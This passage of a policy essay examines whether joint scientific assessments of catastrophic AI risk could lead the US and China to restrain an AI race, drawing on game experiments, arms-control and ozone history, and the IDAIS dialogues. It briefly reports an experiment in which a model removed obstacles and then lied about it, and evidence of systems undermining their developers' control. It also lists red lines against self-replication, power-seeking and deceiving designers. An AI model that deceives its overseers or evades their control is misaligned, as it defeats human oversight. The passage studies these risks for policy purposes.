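To move from 5 to 10 percent, the less worried government would need evidence about 2.1 times as likely to appear if racing leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't. The same evidence would move its rival from 15 to about 27 percent. The gap between them would grow from 10 to about 17 percentage points, but both would be at or above the threshold.

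Requiring evidence to be twice as likely in one world as in the other is not extreme, but experts disagree about whether the laboratory results meet that requirement. A sceptic can argue that a model told to reach a goal "at all costs" will remove obstacles whether or not later systems prove dangerous, so the experiment is weak evidence about which world we are in. A more worried reader will point out that nobody told the model to lie about it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report the experiment but do not estimate how much it should change anyone's mind.

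The reluctance to give a number is understandable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have few methods for putting probabilities on catastrophic AI scenarios and do not agree on the best current practice. It compares AI with nuclear power, where a 1975 American study estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by breaking it into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. That method requires engineers to specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI because it operates in open-ended settings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also gave no estimate of likelihood, and it found no common definition of loss of control, in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, that was clear enough to act on widely.

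Even a probability of loss of control would not give the two governments the number they need. The interim report noted that an irreversible loss of control over some systems is not necessarily catastrophic, and catastrophe could also come from people misusing AI, without any loss of control. Most importantly, the *p* in the worked example is the chance of catastrophe if states race. A government deciding whether to pause would want to compare that with the chance if they held back. Bengio and colleagues observe that competition may press companies to spend less on safeguards, but they don't estimate how much danger this adds. An expert who expected catastrophe at any pace would give a high figure for the risk, but that figure would not be a reason to slow down unless a slower pace left time to find a remedy.

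### Knowing where the danger begins

The AI reports come closer to agreement that a danger exists than to agreement on how large it is or at what point it begins. Experience with climate change suggests that it is not enough for governments to agree that a danger exists. Countries agree that they should prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and in 2009 they adopted a warming limit of 2 degrees Celsius, yet their pledges fell well short of it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used a laboratory game to look for an explanation.

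The experiment involved 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided into groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips to avoid a catastrophe that would cost every member money. Buying chips represented cutting emissions. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but none was binding.

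In the simplest version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In other versions, the loss, the number of chips needed, or both were uncertain. The players knew the range of possible values, and a computerised wheel picked the actual value after they had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version.

| Chips needed | Loss to each player | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Average chips bought by a group |
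|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did no measurable harm. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the best of them still faced an 80 percent chance of it. All four suffered catastrophe when the wheel was spun.

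The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the tenth must spend €6 on 15 chips or lose €15. Buying is then in the player's own interest as well as the group's, which makes this an assurance game. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, because the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together but no individual gains by buying it.

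Players also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold and the loss were both known, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. Groups in that condition pledged about 158 chips on average and bought 77.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) next tested how much uncertainty would make cooperation fail, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They kept the €15 loss and used five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, with 100 students playing each. According to their theory, players should be able to cooperate if the range is narrower than a dividing line, and should fail if it is wider. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip to its buyer, which here is 15/0.95,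 or about 15.8 chips.

The results fitted the theory well. With a range of 145 to 155, four out of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding catastrophe, and each of the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. The figures for the fixed threshold and the widest range are identical to those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers may share those groups. The new evidence comes from the three ranges in between.

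This is discouraging for AI, because nobody can say at what level of capability, or with what safeguards missing, the danger becomes serious. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still difficult to assess the thresholds at which governments should require precautions. They add that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, so it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed even an agreed threshold. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which cooperation suffered most when players did not know even the probabilities, which is closer to the situation with AI.

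Two results give more reason for optimism. A later review of such experiments, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, finds that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula also implies that people can cooperate under more uncertainty about the threshold when the loss is larger. With a loss of €95, they could cooperate even if the threshold might lie anywhere from 100 to 200. If states believed an AI catastrophe would be many times worse than what they would give up by holding back, they might be able to cooperate with only a vague idea of where the danger begins. The experiments did not test losses of that size.

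The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. A player who refused to buy chips could save at most €11, the price of all 20, whereas a state that races alone may gain a lot. The players also had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about the threshold, or to suspect that another player had influenced it. They shared the same uncertainty about the loss, so the result doesn't show that two governments can cooperate when one expects a small loss and the other a large one. Two states may find it easier to coordinate than ten strangers with a single attempt, but the players' small gain from refusing and their trust in the experimenters probably matter more for restraint between rivals. The laboratory groups may therefore have had an easier task than Washington and Beijing.

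### Do consensus reports understate the danger?

Critics of expert panels complain instead that the search for agreement makes the panels too cautious. If many authors must accept a sentence, they will tend to settle on one that nobody strongly objects to. Writers who rely on published research will say little about dangers that researchers have not yet measured, even if many of them are privately worried. In 2007, for example, the IPCC left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its main projections of sea-level rise because it judged the published evidence too thin to quantify them.

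AI is especially prone to this problem. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for clear evidence may wait until it is too late to act. A panel that waits for clear evidence before giving a warning may also warn too late. If that panel is the only source that rival governments both trust, its caution could leave a government believing that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent when it should believe 15 percent.

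Caution can also lead a panel to overstate the risk of catastrophe. This could happen if the panel included many researchers who were worried about catastrophe, and authors may keep a vague warning because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it. Readers can't tell from the absence of a number in the AI reports whether the true number is higher or lower than they suppose.

The usual reply to the critics is that a panel can describe the danger without agreeing about it, by reporting how opinion divides, which assumptions lie behind each view and what evidence would change it. The UN panel's mandate explicitly covers disagreements. Bengio and colleagues do some of this by tracing the dispute over loss of control to differing expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment. They could also publish the spread of experts' probabilities for catastrophe, as they did for faster progress.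 The interim report warned that expert opinion can offer guidance but "cannot replace research".

A report that accurately described experts' disagreement would be more honest than one that forced a consensus, but it might do less to bring two governments' beliefs closer together. If half the experts put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent and half put it at 20 percent, each government could adopt the estimate it preferred. The report would mainly affect a leader who had thought that only cranks took the danger seriously.

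Conditional findings look more promising. Experts who disagree about how likely AI is to escape control might still agree on what would be a serious warning, such as a system that could copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down outside the laboratory. They would then agree on part of where the danger begins, even without agreeing on how likely anyone is to reach it. Such a threshold would be partly a human choice, and Barrett and Dannenberg's work suggests this is a weakness. The players in their games respected a threshold because crossing it guaranteed a loss. Crossing a threshold that states had merely chosen might bring no loss, so states would need to add a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

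### When a warning also advertises the prize

Most of the evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in a competition identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, a result that is both a sign of cyberattack risk and attractive to a military cyber command. The UN panel expects that, if current trends hold, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It also mentions automated chemistry laboratories that speed up materials discovery more than tenfold.

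A small change to the worked example shows why this could matter. Suppose a report leads a government to raise its estimate of catastrophe from 5 to 15 percent, but also to value winning at 2 instead of 1. The government would then prefer a mutual pause only if it put the risk above about 18 percent, up from 10. Although its estimate has tripled, it would still race against a rival that paused. How often this happens depends on what leaders already believe. A report would add little to the ambitions of Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world".

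Reports on capabilities can also reveal how close the race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that compete to build a dangerous technology. Each state decides how much of its capability to give up for safety. More safety lowers its performance in the race but makes a disaster less likely if it wins. A disaster harms both states equally. The model also includes the decisiveness of the race, which is how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. With its formula, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of victory when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10.

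Learning about a rival's capability can make states more or less careful, depending on how close they are. If they discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. But they cut back sharply on safety if they discover they are close, because even a small cut could decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer on the whole when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, except when the race is highly decisive.

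In the extreme case of this set-up, the better performer always wins, and each state considers losing as bad as a disaster. A leader whose capability is 0.8 above its rival's can give up 0.8 for safety and still match a rival that has abandoned safety, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead is only 0.2, the leader can give up no more than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Two states that knew they were this close would be in a very dangerous race, even though both understood the danger perfectly.

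Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Bengio and colleagues report evidence for both. They find that performance has improved predictably with more computing power, which would favour the state with the most chips. They also find that particular abilities can appear suddenly, and that estimates of how fast algorithms are improving vary widely.

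The result concerns information about capabilities, so it is not an argument against telling governments that AI is dangerous. An expert panel could try to limit the side effect by describing hazards without ranking countries. This is difficult because the evidence of danger is mostly what the best systems can do, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. The UN panel includes the two countries' shares of computing power in its summary to show how unequal access to AI is, but a defence ministry can use the same figures to judge how far ahead or behind its country is.

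## How agreement among scientists reaches governments

Few heads of government read scientific assessments, so findings about catastrophe usually reach them through advisers, officials and other scientists. Political scientists have studied this route since the early 1990s, and much of their work builds on the idea of an epistemic community.

### What makes a group of experts a community

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. They may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

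- values and principles that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and how policies could change the outcome;
- tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning that they apply their skills to the same problems, presumably because they think people will be better off.

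AI researchers as a whole don't qualify, because they disagree about whether and how people might lose control of AI systems. The smaller group that signs joint warnings comes closer. But a group that shares values and pursues common policy goals is partly a group of advocates, so a government has some reason to see it that way.

Haas describes how such a group changes policy. The process starts when leaders are uncertain about a problem because its outcome depends on what other states do and they can only partly estimate its consequences. They ask for advice, and the experts interpret the problem for them. As leaders come to rely on the experts, they delegate work to them, and some experts gain positions in ministries and international secretariats. The experts' views then become part of how those institutions work, so cooperation can continue after the balance of power that first supported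 it has shifted.

According to Haas, leaders want experts to explain how some physical or social process works, not to guess at other states' intentions or the probability of particular events. Experts can help leaders judge the risk of catastrophe by explaining how control of an AI system might fail. But Haas's theory gives experts no special role in judging whether a rival will pause.

Haas also cautions that how far states follow the experts still depends strongly on the international distribution of power. A study in the same journal issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl", and AI is not such an area. The evidence for the theory is also thinner than its popularity suggests. Cross (2013) defends the idea in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* but faults researchers for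 doing too little broad comparative work. Studies of cases in which experts got their way can't show how often united experts fail.

### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

Around 1960, a group of American scientists and strategists came to think that defending a country against nuclear missiles was dangerous, although most people thought it obvious that a country should do so if it could. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's. A defence that can stop 100 missiles would be of little use to a country attacked with 1,000, but it would allow the attacker to stop every missile its victim had left. Such a defence could make striking first more tempting, and the other country would build more missiles to be sure that some got through.

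Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how the group's ideas moved from American seminars into a treaty. The group consisted of several factions whose common ground united them against their intellectual rivals. Some members had direct access to the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. Working on a government study of nuclear war in the 1950s had convinced one of them, Jerome Wiesner, that no amount of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life while the Soviet Union was prepared to match the American effort. The American government used the group's ideas as its basis for negotiating, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each of them to two small defensive sites.

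This case differs from what advocates of joint assessments have in mind, since no joint report came before the treaty. Adler stresses that the ideas came from a national group of experts, whose own government adopted them first and then took them to its rival.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) covers the Soviet side. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and in a smaller bilateral study group. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued against missile defence to Soviet colleagues, who found the argument strange. Some of them later took it up at home. In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American case when he met President Johnson. The next month Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in favour of a moratorium on missile defences. Evangelista argues that the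 centralised Soviet system made it hard for new ideas to reach the few people who decided policy, but let those people change policy quickly once they were convinced.

The treaty has other explanations. The Soviet missile defence system around Moscow was expensive and had technical problems. In 1967 the United States announced its own system, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American engineers would build a better one. They agreed to talks in June 1968, within days of a Senate vote to fund the American system. By 1969 the American programme was so unpopular that it survived in the Senate by a single vote, which gave President Nixon a reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles, so it could accept limits as an equal.

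Leaders with these motives could have signed the same treaty without accepting that defence was destabilising, so its text can't show how much the scientists mattered. Sakharov's letter is better evidence. It shows that the argument had reached the leadership before the American announcement, but not that the leaders believed it. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, lists the ABM Treaty among the agreements that Pugwash helped to achieve. "Helped" is probably the right word, because the scientists gave both governments a reason for limits that neither had to present as a concession, but both also had ordinary reasons to want limits at the time.

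Links between scientists don't always survive a change in politics. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, traces the decade's programmes to a network of scientists and strategists, but many of those programmes eventually faltered.

### The ozone layer

Scientific assessment looks most effective in the case of the ozone layer, partly because of the timing. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A major international assessment by about 150 scientists followed in 1986. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by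 the end of the century.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had not yet shown what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The strongest evidence that CFCs caused it came from research flights over Antarctica, whose first results appeared about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments replaced the protocol's 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out.

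These dates suggest assessments had some influence. Governments agreed on a partial cut when the general mechanism was plausible, and on a full phase-out after the evidence became much stronger. DuPont's reversal is perhaps the clearest sign, because the company had resisted a full phase-out until shortly after the panel's report.

The American alarm also aroused suspicion in Europe. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans thought the United States was using an ozone scare to help its chemical companies, which they believed had substitutes ready. DuPont's decision in 1986 to support international limits added to this suspicion. The Europeans signed anyway, so a state can suspect its rival's motives and still accept an agreement. But the rivalry was commercial, and no state's military position depended on refrigerants.

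A more serious objection is that the United States had no dilemma for the science to solve, because it stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol even if it acted alone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports the American government's estimates. Carrying out the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. It would gain about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer, and about $1.4 trillion if none did. The estimates ran far into the future and depended on the value that officials placed on a life, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 for acting alone to cost more than it gained.

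In the worked example for AI, a state that pauses alone gets its worst outcome, whereas a state that cut its CFC emissions alone was much better off. Governments learned about their own interests from the ozone assessments, and for the largest producer that was nearly enough reason to cut emissions. The ozone case is therefore a good precedent for hoping that an AI assessment could lead a government to take precautions that benefit it whatever its rival does, but a weaker one for hoping that it could lead two states to hold back only because each expects the other to.

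### Five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI. Four scientists convened the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions.

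Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main danger | How soon | New proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, and future systems that escape human control | "In the coming decades" | Compulsory registration of powerful models; red lines that trigger a shutdown |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | "Within our lifetimes" | Five specific red lines; access to markets only for countries that enforce them |
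| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use | "At any time" | Early-warning thresholds; an international body; ways to verify other states' claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Already visible in some systems | Red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state groups | Within a year for some cyberattacks | Delayed release of dangerous models; mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders |

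The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific about what AI systems must never do. It forbids them from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help, unduly increasing their own power, substantially helping to design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or consistently misleading their designers about whether they could do any of these things. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also compared the situation with the Cold War, when, in their view, cooperation between scientists and governments helped avert a nuclear catastrophe.

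In Venice, the scientists asked for thresholds set below the red lines, so that a developer would have to provide stronger evidence of safety before its model got too close to them. When they later met in Shanghai, according to IDAIS, they cited laboratory evidence that some systems already had both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

The London statement shifts the subject to attacks carried out with AI. Its full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predict that non-state groups with very few resources will get access to some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, and they warn that biological misuse will soon follow. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They mention loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one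 of the dangers that will come later, and they do not use the word "existential", which the Oxford and Beijing signatories had both used.

This is progress in some ways. Governments can check a forecast about the next 12 months, whereas nobody in office today will have to answer for a claim about the coming decades. Rivals can also agree fairly easily that neither wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals. But a danger from third parties gives them less reason to slow the race, because each state could meet much of it by hardening its infrastructure and restricting who may use its best models, while still developing better ones as fast as it could. The London signatories ask for delays in releasing dangerous models, not for a pause in building them. In moving towards what governments would accept, the scientists moved away from the belief that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance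 game.

### Did the organisers choose people who already agreed?

A sceptical official could dismiss all five statements by arguing that the organisers invited people who were already worried about AI. The Safe AI Forum runs the dialogues, and its *Our mission* states that it exists to promote global coordination that minimises extreme risks from AI. Its head, Fynn Heide, had earlier co-written *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to making such meetings as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks. Neither document describes an attempt to sample scientific opinion. The four convenors have also signed every statement, so the five statements are closer to one opinion updated four times than to five independent findings.

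Suppose China had 2,000 senior AI researchers and only one in 50 feared a catastrophe. Those 40 people would still be more than enough to fill the Chinese seats at a meeting, and the meeting's statement would be the same as if half of the 2,000 feared a catastrophe. A unanimous statement from such a meeting is therefore very weak evidence of what Chinese researchers in general believe, and a survey would be much stronger evidence.

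The objection is weaker against the claim that the dialogues have influence. Haas defines an epistemic community as people who already agree, and such a community doesn't have to be representative to change policy. It does need standing, which the Chinese signatories have. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also include the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and a co-founder of StepFun, whose companies could lose money under tighter rules.

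The Chinese participants also express their worries to domestic audiences. At a large state-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote this speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and judge that his group is genuinely concerned about catastrophe.

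The statements are most informative where they go against a participant's national interest. Many of the leading developers of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese. In February 2025 Fu publicly defended the safety of such models against Bengio's warnings. Yet in London, Yao and Zhang signed a statement that delays are "particularly important" for the most advanced open models, because nobody can recall them after release. Even if the convenors invited only worried people, scientists who mainly wanted to help Chinese companies would have been unlikely to agree to that sentence.

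### Traces in Chinese policy

The participants believe that the dialogues have changed policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used the results in making policy and regulations, but he named no policy. The organisers report that senior officials who met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 "expressed enthusiasm", but officials often express enthusiasm when Nobel and Turing laureates visit.

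Similar wording is good evidence of influence only if it is unusual, appeared later than its supposed source, and could have passed from one document to the other. Much of the Chinese language about control predates its supposed source. In 2021 an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that the world must not let AI become a "runaway wild horse" and must be able to press a stop button. Other texts use wording too general to trace to any one source. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which came four months after the Beijing red lines, promises "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness".

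The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association matches the scientists' statements much more closely. The association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched in Paris in February 2025. Its document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, calls for "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could bring catastrophe. The Venice statement also puts these two requests side by side. Another passage in the document covers tracking the most advanced systems and being able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". In the Beijing statement, the scientists had wanted governments to have visibility into the most advanced AI and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

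Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were among the people who signed the Beijing and Venice statements and also helped to build the association. They carried their ideas into a body with official backing, but this doesn't show that anyone more powerful adopted those ideas. The Chinese version of the document is also milder than the English in one respect, as it calls for early warning of dangerous systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

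Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and searched hundreds of Chinese documents to find out why the government supported the association. They conclude that the government probably wanted mainly to take part in international discussions about AI. In mid-2025, when they wrote, the association's main job was to represent China abroad. It had no apparent staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test Chinese models the way the British institute tests Western ones. They describe the people behind it as a minority in a policy community that cares mostly about growth. In Haas's terms, these experts had gained recognition but little administrative power.

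China's domestic rules also draw on a mixture of sources. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, already listed the risk that AI could replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Self-replication and power-seeking resemble the red lines of six months earlier, but AI researchers everywhere had discussed both for years. Version 2.0, in 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state newspaper *China Daily*, reports approvingly that Bengio and colleagues highlighted the framework in the *International AI Safety Report*. The idea may therefore have passed from the Chinese government to scientists as well as from scientists to the government.

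Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues trace these commitments to promises that companies had made at a governmental summit in Seoul. Two officials of the alliance signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai only after the commitments were made, so their signatures are not evidence that the dialogues produced the commitments.

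China's top leaders have become more explicit in their concern about AI. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi Jinping repeated that list in a speech in Shanghai and added that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation from Xi comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. The memo collects only encouraging remarks, so it shows that Chinese leaders make them but not how much influence the remarks have.

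The words may also mean different things to different people. The Chinese Communist Party has long tightly managed what citizens can read, which gives it a reason to want "controllable" AI apart from any concern about catastrophe. When the Party's leaders called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not AI escaping human control.

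Chinese scientists probably helped put loss of control on the agenda. Xue chaired the advisory body that wrote the 2021 norms, and Singer and colleagues find that some Chinese experts had worried about catastrophe since the late 2010s. But this influence began before the dialogues with Western scientists, so it is better evidence of what national experts can do than of what joint statements can do. The dialogues seem to have given these experts a more precise vocabulary and more prestige at home. That resembles Adler's account of missile defence, in which domestic experts with access to power did most of the persuading.

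### The American side

American documents influenced by the dialogues are harder to find. The closest resemblance is in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on the training of very large models. This requirement was similar to the registration that the Oxford scientists recommended. The order also listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers of such models. But Biden's officials had been drafting the order for months, and he signed it a day before the scientists published their statement. American experts had also made similar arguments directly to the White House.

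The order does illustrate the last of Haas's steps, and how it can fail. Experts had gained a place in the administration through the new AI Safety Institute, and companies had begun to file reports. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and in June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute kept many of its functions, but a change of president was enough to remove the official concern with catastrophe that supported them. Evangelista describes the reverse pattern in the Soviet Union. In the United States, experts can get into government relatively easily, but they may not stay long enough for their views to take hold.

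The dialogues have also had less contact with Washington than with Beijing. IDAIS reports that the scientists met senior Chinese officials after the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, but mentions no similar meeting with senior American officials. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only employee of a major American AI developer on the lists of signatories for the first four meetings. This matters because companies, universities and specialist groups hold most of the knowledge about the risks of the best systems, while government has the authority to act on it, as *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) points out. In the United States, executives of the leading companies can speak to the president without a Track II dialogue.

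American policy moved back towards safety in June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, describes them as placing AI safety within a national security framework. Xiao's list of the risks they emphasise includes cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and malicious use, but not loss of control. Two months earlier, the London signatories had asked governments to attend to almost exactly the listed risks, but nothing in the record connects their request to the American documents. A simpler explanation is that American officials were alarmed by what AI systems could already do. The signatories themselves observed that, by April 2026, these systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser.

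The clearest documentary trace of the dialogues outside China is in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The report cites both the Oxford and the Beijing statements by name. The citations prove that someone at the agency had the texts, which similar wording alone could not, but the agency doesn't decide how fast anyone builds AI.

By the summer of 2026 the two governments had come closest to agreement on misuse by terrorists and criminals. The chair of the July conference where Xi spoke called for cooperation against it, and Xiao considers it the most promising subject for the official talks that the two presidents had agreed to start. Xi had also spoken publicly about loss of control, a danger that a race would itself increase, but the American documents, in Xiao's account, emphasized other matters. If those statements and documents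 reflect what the two leaders believe, China is the more worried state in the worked example and the United States still needs persuading.

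## Why a state would doubt a report its rival endorses

A scientific panel's finding can reach a head of government and still change nothing, because the leader wonders why the rival signed it. This doubt is often reasonable rather than a sign of paranoia or bad faith, since a government can have good grounds to discount a warning that is true.

### What it would take to agree

A theorem suggests that two honest governments should end up with the same estimate of the danger. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those new probabilities are common knowledge between them.

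In his example, two people consider a coin of unknown bias, and both start out thinking every bias equally likely. One has seen a single toss land heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The other has seen a single toss land tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to exchange revised figures several times, but the figures will eventually match.

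The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. If in every one of them the first person would say two thirds and the second would say one third, then the average probability of the event across those situations would have to be both two thirds and one third, which is a contradiction.

Two governments that met Aumann's conditions could not openly keep disagreeing, with one putting the risk at 5 percent and the other at 15 percent. Rival states can fail to meet those conditions in at least three ways.

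The two states may not share priors, which means they could believe different things even if they had the same information. Aumann reports the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people should have the same priors, but Aumann was not sure of this, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. One government may simply start out expecting new technologies to turn out well. An assessment that pools the two states' evidence can't give them the same starting assumptions.

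Rival states may also handle evidence badly, or suspect each other of doing so. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. A leadership whose economic plans depend on AI would find a warning about AI unpleasant, and so might disregard it.

The third condition, common knowledge of the probabilities, is the hardest for rivals to meet. It requires more than each knowing the other's figure. Aumann gives an example in which one person puts the probability at one half and the other at one third. Each knows the other's figure, but they still differ because the second isn't sure that the first knows hers. He writes that the figures do become common knowledge if the two people tell them to each other "and trust each other". If Beijing announces that it puts the risk at 15 percent, everyone will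 know about the announcement, but Washington won't know whether Beijing believes the figure. Friendly governments might also have different priors or poor judgement, but rivals have a motive to misstate what they think.

### Every state gains if its rival is afraid

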